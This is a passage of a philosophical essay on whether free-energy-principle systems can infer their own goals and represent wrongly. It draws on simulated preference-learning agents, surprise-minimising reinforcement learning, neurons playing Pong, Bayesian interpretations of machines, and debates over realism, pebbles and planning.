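The hole-seeking agent has a goal that nobody gave it. But the counts only record what the agent has mostly done, which is a regularity rather than a norm. We need a further reason to say that the agent should keep doing it.

An agent could miscount. If it was at R and recorded L, its preferences would misrepresent its history. This would be an error about the past, and correcting it would not show that L was worth visiting.

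The agent's ten visits can't be unrepresentative in the way that a forecaster's small sample of rainy days can. Her sample can mislead her because the climate has a rate of rainfall that she is trying to estimate. But how often the agent will visit L in the long run depends partly on the preference it forms now, so there is no independent long-run frequency for the preference to get right or wrong.

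The remaining possibility is that the goal is bad for the agent. Suppose L contains a slow poison. This seems to be the clearest case of a mistaken preference, but the poison affects neither the counts nor the risk unless the agent already prefers not to be poisoned. The standard for calling the preference a mistake has to come from somewhere else, such as a history of selection, the agent's survival or another preference.

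Sajid and colleagues suggest that the outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability in its environment, and they count an agent as successful if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours. The agent that learned to seek the hole meets that criterion. But falling into the hole did the simulated agent no lasting harm, because the next episode put it back at the start. A real animal that learned to prefer whatever had happened to it most often could suffer lasting harm.

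This kind of learning also only partly supports Hohwy's contrast with teleosemantics. The agent acquires its preferences through its own activity, as Hohwy says a system can, but they are still a product of its history, and Shea already allows an individual's recent past to create functions. It is less clear that mere repetition would count as learning from feedback in Shea's sense, because the agent repeats an outcome whether or not it benefited from it.

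### Agents that preferred grey walls

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, used the same counting rule with neural networks that learn a model of their environment. They trained the networks first, then froze them and let only the agent's preferences change over 50 episodes. The preferences started uniform, and the agent received no reward. Each experiment used ten random seeds.

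In one environment, a frozen lake of 16 by 16 squares, the researchers varied how often the map changed. They measured exploration by how far the agent's path in one episode strayed from its path in another. When the map stayed constant, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small area and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, the agents again settled into habits. Each had learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one of them, however the map changed.

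The other environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles that changed from time to time. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attributed this to how quickly preferences for grey accumulated, the small number of distinct states in the room, and a model that predicted the future well.

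An agent facing a blank wall is in much the same situation as one in the original dark room. The reply to the dark room problem was that animals expect to be elsewhere, but an agent that learns its expectations from what it sees can learn to expect a wall. The reply therefore works only if the agent's expectations have another source, or if its surroundings are varied enough to keep it from doing so.

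The designers had also fixed much in advance, including the counting rule, the learning rate, the formula for choosing actions and the categories over which the agents could form preferences. When the agents learned preferences over types of reward signal instead of states, they tended to prefer neutral tiles because these covered so much of the map. Sajid and colleagues conclude that distinct patterns of behaviour require a rich set of categories. They also warn against using the method where people need to control what an agent does, as in a self-driving car, because it leaves the designer no way to specify the agent's goals.

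### Minimising surprise in Tetris and Doom

A simpler method has produced behaviour that looks much more purposeful. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which gives them no reward for the task. During each episode, the agent uses the states it has visited so far to estimate how probable different states are. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of that state's estimated probability, so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. With the counts from the example above, an agent would receive −0.29 for going to L and −1.39 for going to R.

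The estimate starts afresh in every episode, but the agent gets better at choosing actions across episodes. Because it maximises the total over an episode, it can learn to accept a large surprise now if that leads to smaller ones later.

- In Tetris, the agents played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training. They stopped losing games, and did as well as agents that the researchers trained to avoid losing.
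- In two scenarios from the video game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs.
- A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while the researchers threw objects at it.

The agent avoids full Tetris boards and falls because they are unfamiliar, at least early in an episode. It doesn't need to be told that they are bad. But the researchers deliberately chose what they call unstable environments, which become disorderly unless the agent intervenes. In a stable environment, an agent could keep its surprise low without doing anything interesting, as in the dark room problem.

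Berseth and colleagues measured the difference by comparing each agent with one that acts at random. In one of the Doom scenarios, minimising surprise lowered the entropy of the states the agent visited by 43.1, while seeking novelty hardly changed it. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered the entropy by only 2.9, while seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

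Seeking familiar states was not always enough, even in unstable environments. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agents found the safe room only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring. How a state was defined also made a large difference, because a change that the definition leaves out cannot count as surprising. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could use this definition to specify tasks without writing a reward.

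The researchers also changed the agent's goal even more directly, by putting a picture of a Tetris board into its record of past states before play began. The agent then built towards the pattern in the picture, whether that was a box or a checkerboard. Its learning rule was the same in both cases. The researchers had set the goal by adding a state to the record that the agent had never experienced.

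### Neurons playing Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a similar idea with living cells. The researchers grew human and mouse neurons on a chip of electrodes and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture according to the ball's position, and the computer moved the paddle up or down according to the activity in two other regions of the chip.

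The researchers chose what happened after a hit or a miss. After a hit, the culture received predictable stimulation at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, it received unpredictable stimulation at 5 hertz for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. They reasoned that if neurons minimise surprise, the cultures should come to avoid the activity that led to unpredictable stimulation, and so learn to hit the ball.

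They analysed 399 sessions, including 239 in which neurons received the game's signals. The other sessions were controls that used no cells, simulated random activity, or neurons that received no information about the game. Average hits per rally increased significantly between the first 5 minutes and the next 15 only for the neurons that received the signals. Human cells performed worse than the controls without living cells at first, but better than all the controls by the end.

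A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the same stimuli as before. For others, the researchers replaced those stimuli with silence, though the ball still restarted in a random direction after a miss. A third group received no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced back and the game continued. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time, although those that received silence did better in the later period than those with no feedback.

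This experiment is more relevant to Hohwy's argument than the simulations are, because any preference the cells had for predictable input was their own and not written in by a programmer. But the evidence that they had such a preference is indirect. The stimuli for a hit and a miss differed in frequency and duration as well as predictability, so something other than predictability could have changed the connections between the neurons.

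One measurement also fits the explanation poorly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but when adjusted for how much the neurons fired, it was even higher after silence. If the cultures learned by avoiding surprise in this sense, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from unpredictable stimulation. The researchers note that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match the unpredictability of its input.

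They define "sentience" as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require the cells to feel anything. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, points out that the team had defined the sensory and motor areas in advance. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study, compares such cultures with deep reinforcement learning, but comparing how efficiently they learn the game wouldn't show where the goal of playing it came from.

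Hitting the ball was a goal for these cultures only because the experimenters had linked it to predictable stimulation. Similarly, square 8 was a goal for the agent on the frozen lake only while the Frisbee was there. If the researchers' hypothesis is right, swapping the feedback for hits and misses should teach a culture to miss the ball.

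## Whether a system's behaviour settles which goals it has

Someone who saw only the paddle in the Pong experiment would conclude that the neurons were learning to hit the ball, not to avoid unpredictable stimulation. Both descriptions fit the paddle's movements. Hohwy discusses a general version of this problem alongside the puzzle about dogs and sheep, because in both, several readings fit everything the system does.

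### Beliefs and costs behind one umbrella

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent's choice depends on how probable it thinks each state of the world is and on a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it on a dry day has a utility of −1 for her, getting wet without it has a lower utility, and the other outcomes have a utility of 0. Here are three possible explanations of her choice.

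| Her probability of rain | Her cost of getting wet | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | Expected cost of carrying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Carrying the umbrella is the better choice in every row. She may think rain is as likely as not and mind getting wet twice as much as carrying an umbrella she doesn't need, or she may think rain is unlikely and mind getting wet ten times as much.

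Watching her for longer would rule out some explanations. Suppose a drier forecast cuts the odds of rain by 30 percent. If the first explanation is right, her probability of rain falls to 0.41 and she still takes the umbrella. If the second is right, it falls to 0.07 and she leaves the umbrella at home.

The third explanation can remain consistent with her choices after any number of forecasts. Suppose that, after every forecast, her probability of rain under the third explanation is one fifth of her probability under the first. If the probability under the first is x, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella exceeds the expected loss from carrying it by 2x − (1 − x), or 3x − 1. Under the third, the difference is 14(x/5) − (1 − x/5), which is also 3x − 1. The two explanations therefore predict the same choice every morning, and both describe a coherent reasoner.

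An observer could offer a person a bet on rain and work out her probability of rain from the odds she accepts, but only if money is worth the same to her on wet and dry days. If she needs money for a taxi when it rains, the odds she accepts also depend on that need.

Hohwy uses the complete class theorem to generalise the problem. As he uses it, the theorem implies that any observed behaviour is optimal under some prior, whatever the loss function, and under some loss function, whatever the prior. The second claim is easy to show, because all behaviour is optimal under a loss function that assigns every outcome the same loss.

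The first half is too strong, because the theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, covers only admissible rules. A rule is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Someone who hates getting wet and knows that dark clouds usually bring rain, but carries an umbrella only under clear skies, is following an inadmissible rule. No prior probability of rain makes this behaviour optimal, so an observer would have to attribute different costs to this person or a different view of clouds. Restricting the theorem to admissible rules doesn't remove the problem, because the earlier woman with the umbrella behaves sensibly and her behaviour is still ambiguous.

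Hohwy says that active inference resolves the ambiguity by turning losses into prior beliefs. The agent's prior preferences give a high-cost outcome a low probability. In the umbrella example, we can treat the four combinations of weather and umbrella as outcomes and make the preference for each proportional to e^−cost. Her preferences then give getting wet a probability of 0.054 on the first explanation and about one in three million on the third. On both, leaving the umbrella has an expected free energy 0.5 nats higher than carrying it, so she carries it on 62 percent of such mornings. Active inference has therefore only relabelled the ambiguity, because the observer still can't tell whether a belief about the weather or a preference about getting wet explains her behaviour.

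Using a single distribution for both beliefs and preferences would remove the ambiguity about an agent's goals. Keeping the two separate protects those goals from ordinary learning, but it also brings the ambiguity back.

Hohwy also points out that if the woman leaves her umbrella at home one dark morning, an observer can always say that her prior has changed and that her choice was optimal under the new one. No decision would then count as a mistake. He therefore defends a norm about how a system's beliefs approach exact inference, which requires more than finding a prior that fits its choices.

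### When an observer can interpret a machine as a reasoner

Perhaps looking inside the system would settle what its behaviour leaves open. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, defined when an observer can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs. Their starting point is a machine that receives inputs and changes its internal state in response, possibly with some randomness. The observer adds two things:

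- a model of an imagined world, which specifies how its hidden state changes and what inputs it produces
- an interpretation map, which assigns to each state of the machine a probability distribution over that hidden state.

The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief, the model and the input.

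One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input, "heads", and down by one for the other, "tails". An observer can suppose that the inputs come from a coin that lands on one side three times in four, and that the counter is working out which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If a count of 0 stands for even odds, a count of 2 stands for odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

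Other readings work equally well. If the imagined coin favours one side only 60 percent of the time, a count of 2 stands for a probability of 0.69. The observer could also keep the first coin but suppose that a count of 0 stands for odds of 9 to 1 against heads, in which case a count of 2 would stand for even odds. The same physical state can encode confidence or complete uncertainty, even though the observer knows exactly how the counter works.

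Still, observers can't assign beliefs however they like. If any input could send a machine from any state to any other, for example, the machine would have only trivial interpretations. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief given the old belief and the input, but the machine could end up in any of its states, so all the states must encode the same belief. Virgo and colleagues conclude that whether a particular interpretation is consistent is in principle an empirical question. The machine's internal dynamics can't determine which of the consistent interpretations is correct.

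In a footnote, they leave open that the wider context might settle which interpretation is correct, for instance if a designer intended one or evolution selected for it. Teleosemanticists appeal to selection, and would say that the count represents whatever made responding to it useful in the past. The formal work gives them some support by showing what present dynamics leave undecided.

A consistent reasoner can also be wrong about the world. For example, the counter's inputs might come from something quite unlike a coin. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, contrast this with the original literature on the free energy principle, which derives a system's model from its actual environment, so the model cannot differ from the environment. They cite a more recent proposal that allows the model and the environment to differ.

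Deriving the model from the environment would settle the umbrella case. If it rains on half of the mornings with a given forecast, the woman's probability is 0.5 and the disutility she assigns to getting wet is 2. But then she could not be wrong about how often it rains, and people often are wrong about such things. The comparison with the free energy principle is only approximate, because the formal results concern exact Bayesian updating in discrete steps, whereas the principle concerns approximate inference in continuous time.

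### What an interpretation in terms of goals requires

A reasoner of this kind has beliefs but no goals. Biehl and Virgo add goals by using a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical description of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. A POMDP specifies the hidden states, the available actions, the possible sensor readings and the reward for each action in each state. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if the machine's states encode beliefs that follow Bayes' rule and its output in each state is the optimal action given the belief.

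They built a machine that meets these conditions from a decision problem with a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and its output switches when that number passes 0.1188. If an observer reads the number as the probability of one of two hidden states, the outputs are optimal for a certain set of rewards, which range from −4 to 4. The machine never observes these rewards, and they need not exist physically. Doubling them would leave the same outputs optimal, and setting them to zero would make any outputs optimal.

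Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP. The goal therefore belongs to the pair, and a machine without an interpretation doesn't have one. They don't claim that this is the only possible definition.

Their approach is related to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett recommends taking this stance when it improves prediction. That test would rule out many far-fetched goals, but it could not distinguish between the first and third explanations of the umbrella, which make identical predictions.

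*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) and its technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), apply the idea to behaviour alone, without reference to a system's internal state. The observer describes the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. Attributing that belief and goal to the system is permissible if its behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

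Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also prove that the deterministic systems are exactly those whose behaviour is the only optimal one under some such description. A deterministic system still generally has many permissible descriptions.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in McGregor and colleagues' framework. Suppose a robot has two attempts to press the correct one of two buttons, and it never finds out whether a press succeeded. It gives the left button a 0.6 probability of being correct and presses it. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner would still give the left button 0.6, having received no new information. But the robot should now press the other button, because if the left one was correct, it has already succeeded. An observer can explain the second press by attributing to the robot a belief updated as if the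 first press had failed. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the belief attributed to the robot depends on the goal attributed to it. They show that the observer can always construct another attribution that explains the same behaviour with ordinary updating.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concerns systems that keep something within bounds, as Hohwy's self-organising systems do. It starts with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of their combined states. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the combined state stays in the good set indefinitely. According to the theorem, an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to its sensors. These beliefs concern what is possible rather than how probable it is,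 and they may be trivial. The theorem covers both an organism that regulates its own temperature and a thermostat that regulates a room's.

The observer has to supply the good set. A thermostat that keeps a room between 20 and 24 degrees also keeps it between 19 and 25, and between 10 and 40. It is a good regulator for all three ranges, and its dynamics don't identify which one it should maintain. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might come from a designer's specification or, for an organism, might represent a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history. They accept that another observer could attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. But they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, so an interpretation isn't entirely the observer's invention.

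Hohwy wants the system to infer its goals, but in this theorem an observer must specify the goal before attributing any beliefs to the system. He could use the states that the system usually visits to specify the good set. That would be a choice about how to interpret the system, and it would need a defence that the theorem doesn't provide.

### Whose model it is

A realist about models can reply that all this shows only what observers cannot work out. On this view, the woman really has one degree of belief about rain and one attitude to getting wet, even if nobody can recover them from her behaviour. Some evidence supports the realist. Depriving a rat of water makes it work harder for water without changing what it has learned about where the water is. If its knowledge and motivation can vary separately, that is a reason to think they are separate in the rat and not just in a scientist's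 equations. The example of the counter shows that even complete knowledge of a mechanism can leave several interpretations open, but a rat's brain constrains them much more than a counter does.

Realists disagree about whether an organism has a model or is one. Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, illustrate the second view with the visual system. One pathway in the brain deals mainly with what an object is and another with where it is. An object's identity and location are independent, since the same object can appear in many places and many objects can appear in the same place. The separate pathways match this independence, so the brain's anatomy is in that sense a model of it, perhaps one that evolution hard-wired.

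If an animal's preferences are part of its anatomy, as the two pathways are, the animal has goals but did not infer them. To infer its goals, it must be able to revise its preferences in the light of evidence. The agents that learned their preferences by counting could do this, although their designers supplied the counting rule.

Pezzulo and Sims leave open whether the free energy principle implies that organisms have internal representations, and argue that the answer depends on what someone already means by a representation. Some people require only internal variables that are separate from what they stand for, which a single cell has. Others require that a system can use those variables before the events they stand for happen, or in their absence, as an animal does when it plans a route.

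The same choice between realism and instrumentalism arises for Markov blankets. They were originally a tool for describing how random variables depend on one another, and a statistician can use one to find which variables she may ignore without supposing that it is an object in the world. A realist holds that organisms' blankets are boundaries that exist whether or not anyone models them. But scientists have drawn such boundaries around cells, animals, symbiotic partnerships and societies. If a honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, the bee has failed to persist but the colony it defended continues. Whether the sting served the system's goal depends on which boundary we draw, so a realist needs to explain either why one boundary is privileged or how several systems with different goals can overlap.

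Instrumentalists hold that the models belong to scientists. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es argues that the literature on the free energy principle confuses models that scientists use to understand organisms with models that organisms use to find their way around. He also argues that realism attributes models to so many things that the notion becomes trivial. Even if an organism's internal states change as the equations describe, he thinks this shows only that they vary with the surroundings, which is not enough for them to represent anything.

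If van Es is right, "the system infers its own goals" describes something in a scientist's model. The scientist writes down p(o), and the equations describe how an agent with those preferences would act. This fits the simulations well, since researchers wrote down the preferences of the agent that looked for a Frisbee. It fits less well with the observation that a thirsty rat's motivation changes whether or not anyone is modelling it. An instrumentalist can accept this and still deny that the rat's motivation is a probability distribution.

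A deflationary view falls between these two and treats the content of an internal state as mathematical. On this view, a brain state might encode a probability of 0.74 for one value of a variable. Calling that value "warm" is an everyday gloss that an observer adds to explain what the animal is doing. A system could compute a new set of preferences in the mathematical sense, but only the gloss would make the result a preference for warmth.

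Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, start from this view and from fictionalism, which treats representations as useful fictions. They end up closer to realism than either. They argue that the mathematics of the free energy principle assigns content to an organism's internal states, and that this is enough for those states to be about something. They call their position "organism-centered fictionalism or instrumentalism". The hidden causes in the model may be fictions, but the organism itself uses them to make sense of its sensations.

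An organism could then have goals of its own without a scientist to interpret it. But Ramstead and colleagues also list determinate content among the accepted requirements for a theory of representation, and the example of the counter shows how hard this requirement is to meet. If several assignments of content fit an organism's internal dynamics, something else has to select one. They mention that organisms acquire content through histories of active inference. If that history selects the content, their account moves towards teleosemantics.

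Friston has also defended the phrase "as if", which appears throughout the literature on the principle. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, his reply to Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*, he explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence. Neural activity at a suitable scale is equivalent to inference under a generative model, so the brain behaves as if it were making sense of its sensations. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. The description is exact at that scale, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. He holds that describing the brain as performing inference needn't involve any approximation either, and that the equivalence justifies a description in terms of purposes.

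However, a system's behaviour may have more than one exact description, and Friston himself says that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations". For example, the first and third explanations of the umbrella both describe the woman's choices exactly. A system that behaves as if it had inferred one goal may also be behaving as if it had inferred another, so the equivalence supports a weaker claim than Hohwy's.

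Friston's essay also contains the beginnings of a reply to instrumentalism. He regards scientific models, including the free energy principle itself, as parts of the generative models of the people who hold them. If an organism has a model only when a scientist uses one to describe it, we can ask what gives the scientist a model. Appealing to a second scientist raises the same question. Van Es could answer by appealing to social practices, which he holds shaped scientific modelling and arose after the mechanisms in organisms. If so, people who take part in these practices could use models to work out their goals, but a frog could not.

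## Whether existence can supply a standard of correctness

Even if the realists are right that a frog has its own model whether or not anyone describes it, Hohwy still has to show that the frog can get something wrong by the standard of that model, and that this standard comes from the frog's existence alone.

### Whether an existing system can break the rule

If following the rule "minimise free energy" is the same as existing, no existing system seems able to break it. Hohwy replies that free energy has to fall only on average. This reply depends on how long a period the average covers, which he does not specify.

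Suppose the system that can have 1,000 different sensations, and spends 99 percent of its time on five of them, has one sensation a minute. Suppose also that its beliefs are always exact, so its free energy equals its surprise. About 14 times a day it has one of the rare sensations, with a surprise of 11.5 nats instead of the usual 1.6. Its average surprise is 2.6 nats over ten minutes that include one rare sensation, 1.8 over an hour that includes one, and 1.7 over a whole day, the same as on any other day. So the system breaks the rule about 14 times a day if we judge it by the minute, but never if we judge it by the day.

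Either answer is a problem for Hohwy. If the period is short, existing systems break the rule all the time, so following it can't be the same as existing. If the period is long, following the rule and existing may coincide, but one bad inference at dusk doesn't break the rule, just as a household that has to balance its budget over the year can overspend in March without breaking its rule.

For Hohwy, a system makes a mistake when its belief diverges from the exact posterior. The example also shows that free energy can rise without the system making a mistake, since its beliefs were exact throughout. Hohwy can therefore say that existence guarantees only a long-run tendency, while Bayes' rule determines what the system should infer at each moment.

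This allows for individual mistakes, but it weakens his answer to the regress about rules, because only the long-run tendency is now the same as existing. A system could reason badly about sheep on a hundred evenings and still exist, so its existence doesn't explain why it should have followed Bayes' rule on any of them.

A long period also extends into the future. Two foxes might fall into a cold river at noon with the same sensations and beliefs. One is swept against a branch, climbs out and lives for another five years. The other drowns. If the period is a lifetime, the first fox's high free energy at noon was a temporary fluctuation, while the second fox's was part of its ceasing to exist, even though the only difference between them was the position of a branch. Averaging over the past alone would avoid this result, but it would then give only a regularity in what each fox had done,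 not yet a norm.

Organisms have many biological rhythms that could supply the right period, and the free energy principle doesn't determine which to use. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) point out that living things are only approximately at a steady state, and only over a specified time, such as the 24 hours of a body clock. But a different period can change what counts as normal. When a hedgehog hibernates, its body temperature falls by more than 20 degrees, which is extraordinary compared with the previous month but normal over a year.

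### A good fit with a harmful model

Even if we knew the right period, Bayes' rule would specify only how a system should reason with the model it has. Statisticians can also compare models by their evidence and prefer the one that best predicted the observations. This works well for someone who observes the world without choosing what to observe. But an agent that acts produces much of what it observes, and it can protect a bad model by doing so.

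Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that dogs usually bite people who approach them. If she is right, a dog she approaches will bite her with probability 0.9. If she is wrong, the probability is 0.01. She crosses the road whenever she sees a dog, and no dog ever bites her. Both hypotheses predict this equally well, so after a thousand crossings she should still be 90 percent sure. She is badly wrong about dogs, even though her reasoning is faultless and her sensations never surprise her.

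A defender of active inference could reply that agents also seek information, but whether the woman ever seeks it by approaching a dog depends on her preferences. If she approached one and it didn't bite, her confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.48. If her preferences give a bite a probability of 0.001, approaching a dog has an expected free energy of 5.4 nats (5.6 for the surprise she expects, minus 0.2 for what she expects to learn). Crossing the road has an expected free energy of almost zero, so she would approach about one dog in 225. If her preferences gave a bite a probability of one in a million, she would approach about one in 60,000 and might never discover her mistake.

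Exploration can therefore correct a false belief if the agent isn't too averse to the test, but it can't correct a harmful preference in the same way. The agent that had come to prefer a place containing a slow poison could learn everything about the poison and still want to be there.

Survival eliminates some bad models, because an animal whose model is bad enough will die. But it leaves others in place, since the woman could live to ninety without ever touching a dog. If we say that the surviving models are the ones that kept their owners alive, we are explaining their presence by selection, much as a teleosemanticist would.

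In a footnote, Hohwy raises the related problem of whether his account rules out odd concepts such as "dog or sheep". He suggests that the free energy principle could allow such a concept if using it helped to minimise free energy. He concedes that the principle would be only a partial solution if the concept were genuine but using it didn't help.

An earlier example shows how free energy might decide between concepts. The pale blur at dusk had a probability of 0.36 under a model that distinguished dogs from sheep. A cruder model with the single category "dog or sheep" could also give the blur that probability, so its surprise would be the same. The models' surprise differs only if the kind of animal affects something else the system senses, such as barking. The finer model can then use the animal's appearance to predict barking, so over many encounters it will usually have lower surprise.

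Minimising free energy favours distinctions that help to predict sensations, and these may not be the ones that matter most to the organism. Someone who eats a death cap mushroom usually feels well for several hours. The difference between this mushroom and an edible one may affect her sensations only once, when it is too late to learn from it.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that active inference is unlike testing scientific hypotheses. They also argue that predictive coding under the free energy principle involves too weak a notion of inference to support the theory that perception is unconscious inference, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. The woman who avoids dogs acts to keep her sensations as she prefers them, whereas a scientist with her hypothesis would try to get near some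 dogs. If Bruineberg and colleagues are right, approximating Bayes' rule in this setting is further from seeking the truth than Hohwy's argument suggests.

In his 2026 book, Hohwy accepts that self-evidencing has a pragmatic, self-serving side, but argues that it still leads to accurate representation. This is plausible when an agent has to deal with the things it has beliefs about. A frog with false beliefs about where flies are will go hungry. It is less plausible for beliefs that the agent's own preferences keep it from ever having to test.

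Hohwy also limits what self-evidencing can justify by claiming that value and ethics cannot arise from it alone. He makes this claim when he asks whether an agent devoted to gathering evidence for itself must be an egotist, and he emphasises the role of democratic discussion.

This limit is compatible with his account of misrepresentation, which needs only a norm for weighing evidence. Someone could weigh evidence perfectly while planning a cruel act. But the limit restricts what he can say about goals. If an agent's preferences ruin its life, self-evidencing can describe how the agent satisfies them and perhaps how it comes to change them, but it provides no basis for judging that they were bad preferences to have.

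Teleosemanticists can't derive ethics from functions either, since some of a mosquito's functions are bad for people. But they have a standard for judging preferences that harm the organism itself, such as the mutant mouse's preference for dehydration.

### Pebbles, tornadoes and planners

Many things persist without being alive. A pebble on a beach can last for centuries, and van Es and Kirchhoff show that it seems to meet the formal conditions for having a Markov blanket. We could treat the molecules on its surface as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states, and the rest as internal states. The sun warms the pebble through its surface, and the pebble later releases heat into its surroundings. We could then describe the pebble as minimising free energy and inferring the causes of its sensations.

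If existence is enough for a standard of correctness, then a pebble ought to remain a pebble, and it fails to some degree each time the sea wears it down. Few people would accept this. This standard would also make misrepresentation too common to distinguish minds from other things.

Friston and Klaas Stephan addressed this problem in 2007 by comparing a stone with a plant. A plant constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff agree that a pebble doesn't need any exchange to remain a pebble, so it isn't at a nonequilibrium steady state. But this distinction doesn't exclude a tornado, which draws in warm, moist air and dissipates when that supply stops. Hohwy mentions tornadoes as a possible non-living system at such a steady state, then sets aside how far the principle extends.

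Another proposal is to use information length, a measure of how much a system's internal states vary, which is small for a pebble and large for an animal. Van Es and Kirchhoff respond by imagining a shingle beach. Each pebble reacts to the waves and the weather in its own way, so the beach's internal variety grows with the number of pebbles. With enough pebbles, its information length might approach that of a bacterium. Information length therefore gives at most a difference of degree between a beach and an organism, and it would be strange if a beach acquired norms by getting bigger.

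Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, thinks that defenders of the principle must either be instrumentalists about goals or attribute goals to everything that stays stable, a view she calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

Hohwy tries to avoid both by restricting which systems count. He suggests that a system must be able to model its expected free energy and choose policies on that basis. A pebble never compares the results of rolling left and rolling right, so on this view it has no goals.

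Defenders of the principle have developed this suggestion into a scale that ranks systems' goal-directedness by how far their models extend in time. The scale draws on the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinctions between kinds of purpose.

- A cup of tea cools towards room temperature. At any moment its rate of cooling depends on its present temperature and surroundings, and not on any prediction about what will happen next. It approaches an end state, but only in a very weak sense of having a goal.
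- Natural selection can produce well-adapted animals, but it acts on the variants that exist now. It doesn't compare the future results of mutations that haven't occurred.
- A woman who expects her tea to scald her adds cold milk. She may first take a small sip to find out how hot it is, which risks a slightly burnt tongue in return for information. She acts on beliefs about what would happen under different policies, and this is goal-directedness in the fullest sense.

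The scale separates the woman from the cup and the tornado for a clear reason. But it now derives goals from planning rather than from existence, since the cup and the tornado exist too. Hohwy's argument that following the rule is equivalent to existing would therefore have to become an argument about planning.

The restriction also excludes many of the cases that theories of content are meant to explain. The bacteria that follow a magnetic field almost certainly don't compare future outcomes, and a frog snapping at a fly may not either. A defender could accept losing these cases, as Dretske did in 1986 when he required learning for determinate content. But then the free energy principle would provide no account of error in the simplest organisms, although it applies to them.

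Having a long-range model doesn't explain where an agent's preferences come from either. The woman's ability to predict the temperature of her tea didn't give her the preference not to burn her tongue. Looking further ahead allows an agent to pursue more distant goals and weigh them against each other, but a plan can be good only if some outcomes already count as better than others.

Machines can plan too. Nave describes the control centre that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. It monitors millions of sensors and keeps the voltage at 400 kilovolts across about 5,000 miles of power lines. It can use forecasts to act before demand rises, for example by having a power station in Wales release water from a mountain reservoir. Its model reaches further into the future than a bacterium's, if a bacterium has one. Hohwy could exclude the control centre because designers chose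 what it does, but that is a different criterion from how far ahead its model reaches.

### Stability and survival

Nave uses the control centre mainly to show that keeping something stable is different from staying alive. The British cybernetician William Ross Ashby had denied any deep difference between the two. For him, survival was stability despite disturbance, and a learning animal differed from a pendulum returning to rest mainly in the complexity of its mechanism. Nave argues that the free energy principle inherits this view. If a system's goal is the state in which we are most likely to find it, a pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down.

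The control centre depends on its own success to some extent. If it failed to balance the grid, there would be a blackout, and once its backup generators ran out of fuel it would stop working. But its copper wires and silicon transistors would still be there. When the power returned, it could start again as before.

A cell is different because it is precarious. Its enzymes and membrane break down constantly, and it survives only as long as its metabolism repairs or replaces them. If it goes without energy for too long, it falls apart and cannot be restarted.

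A probability distribution over states does not always reflect this difference. A cell and a machine could each spend 99 percent of their time within a narrow range of temperatures and return to it equally quickly after a disturbance. Their average surprise about temperature would be the same, even though only the cell would be rebuilding itself.

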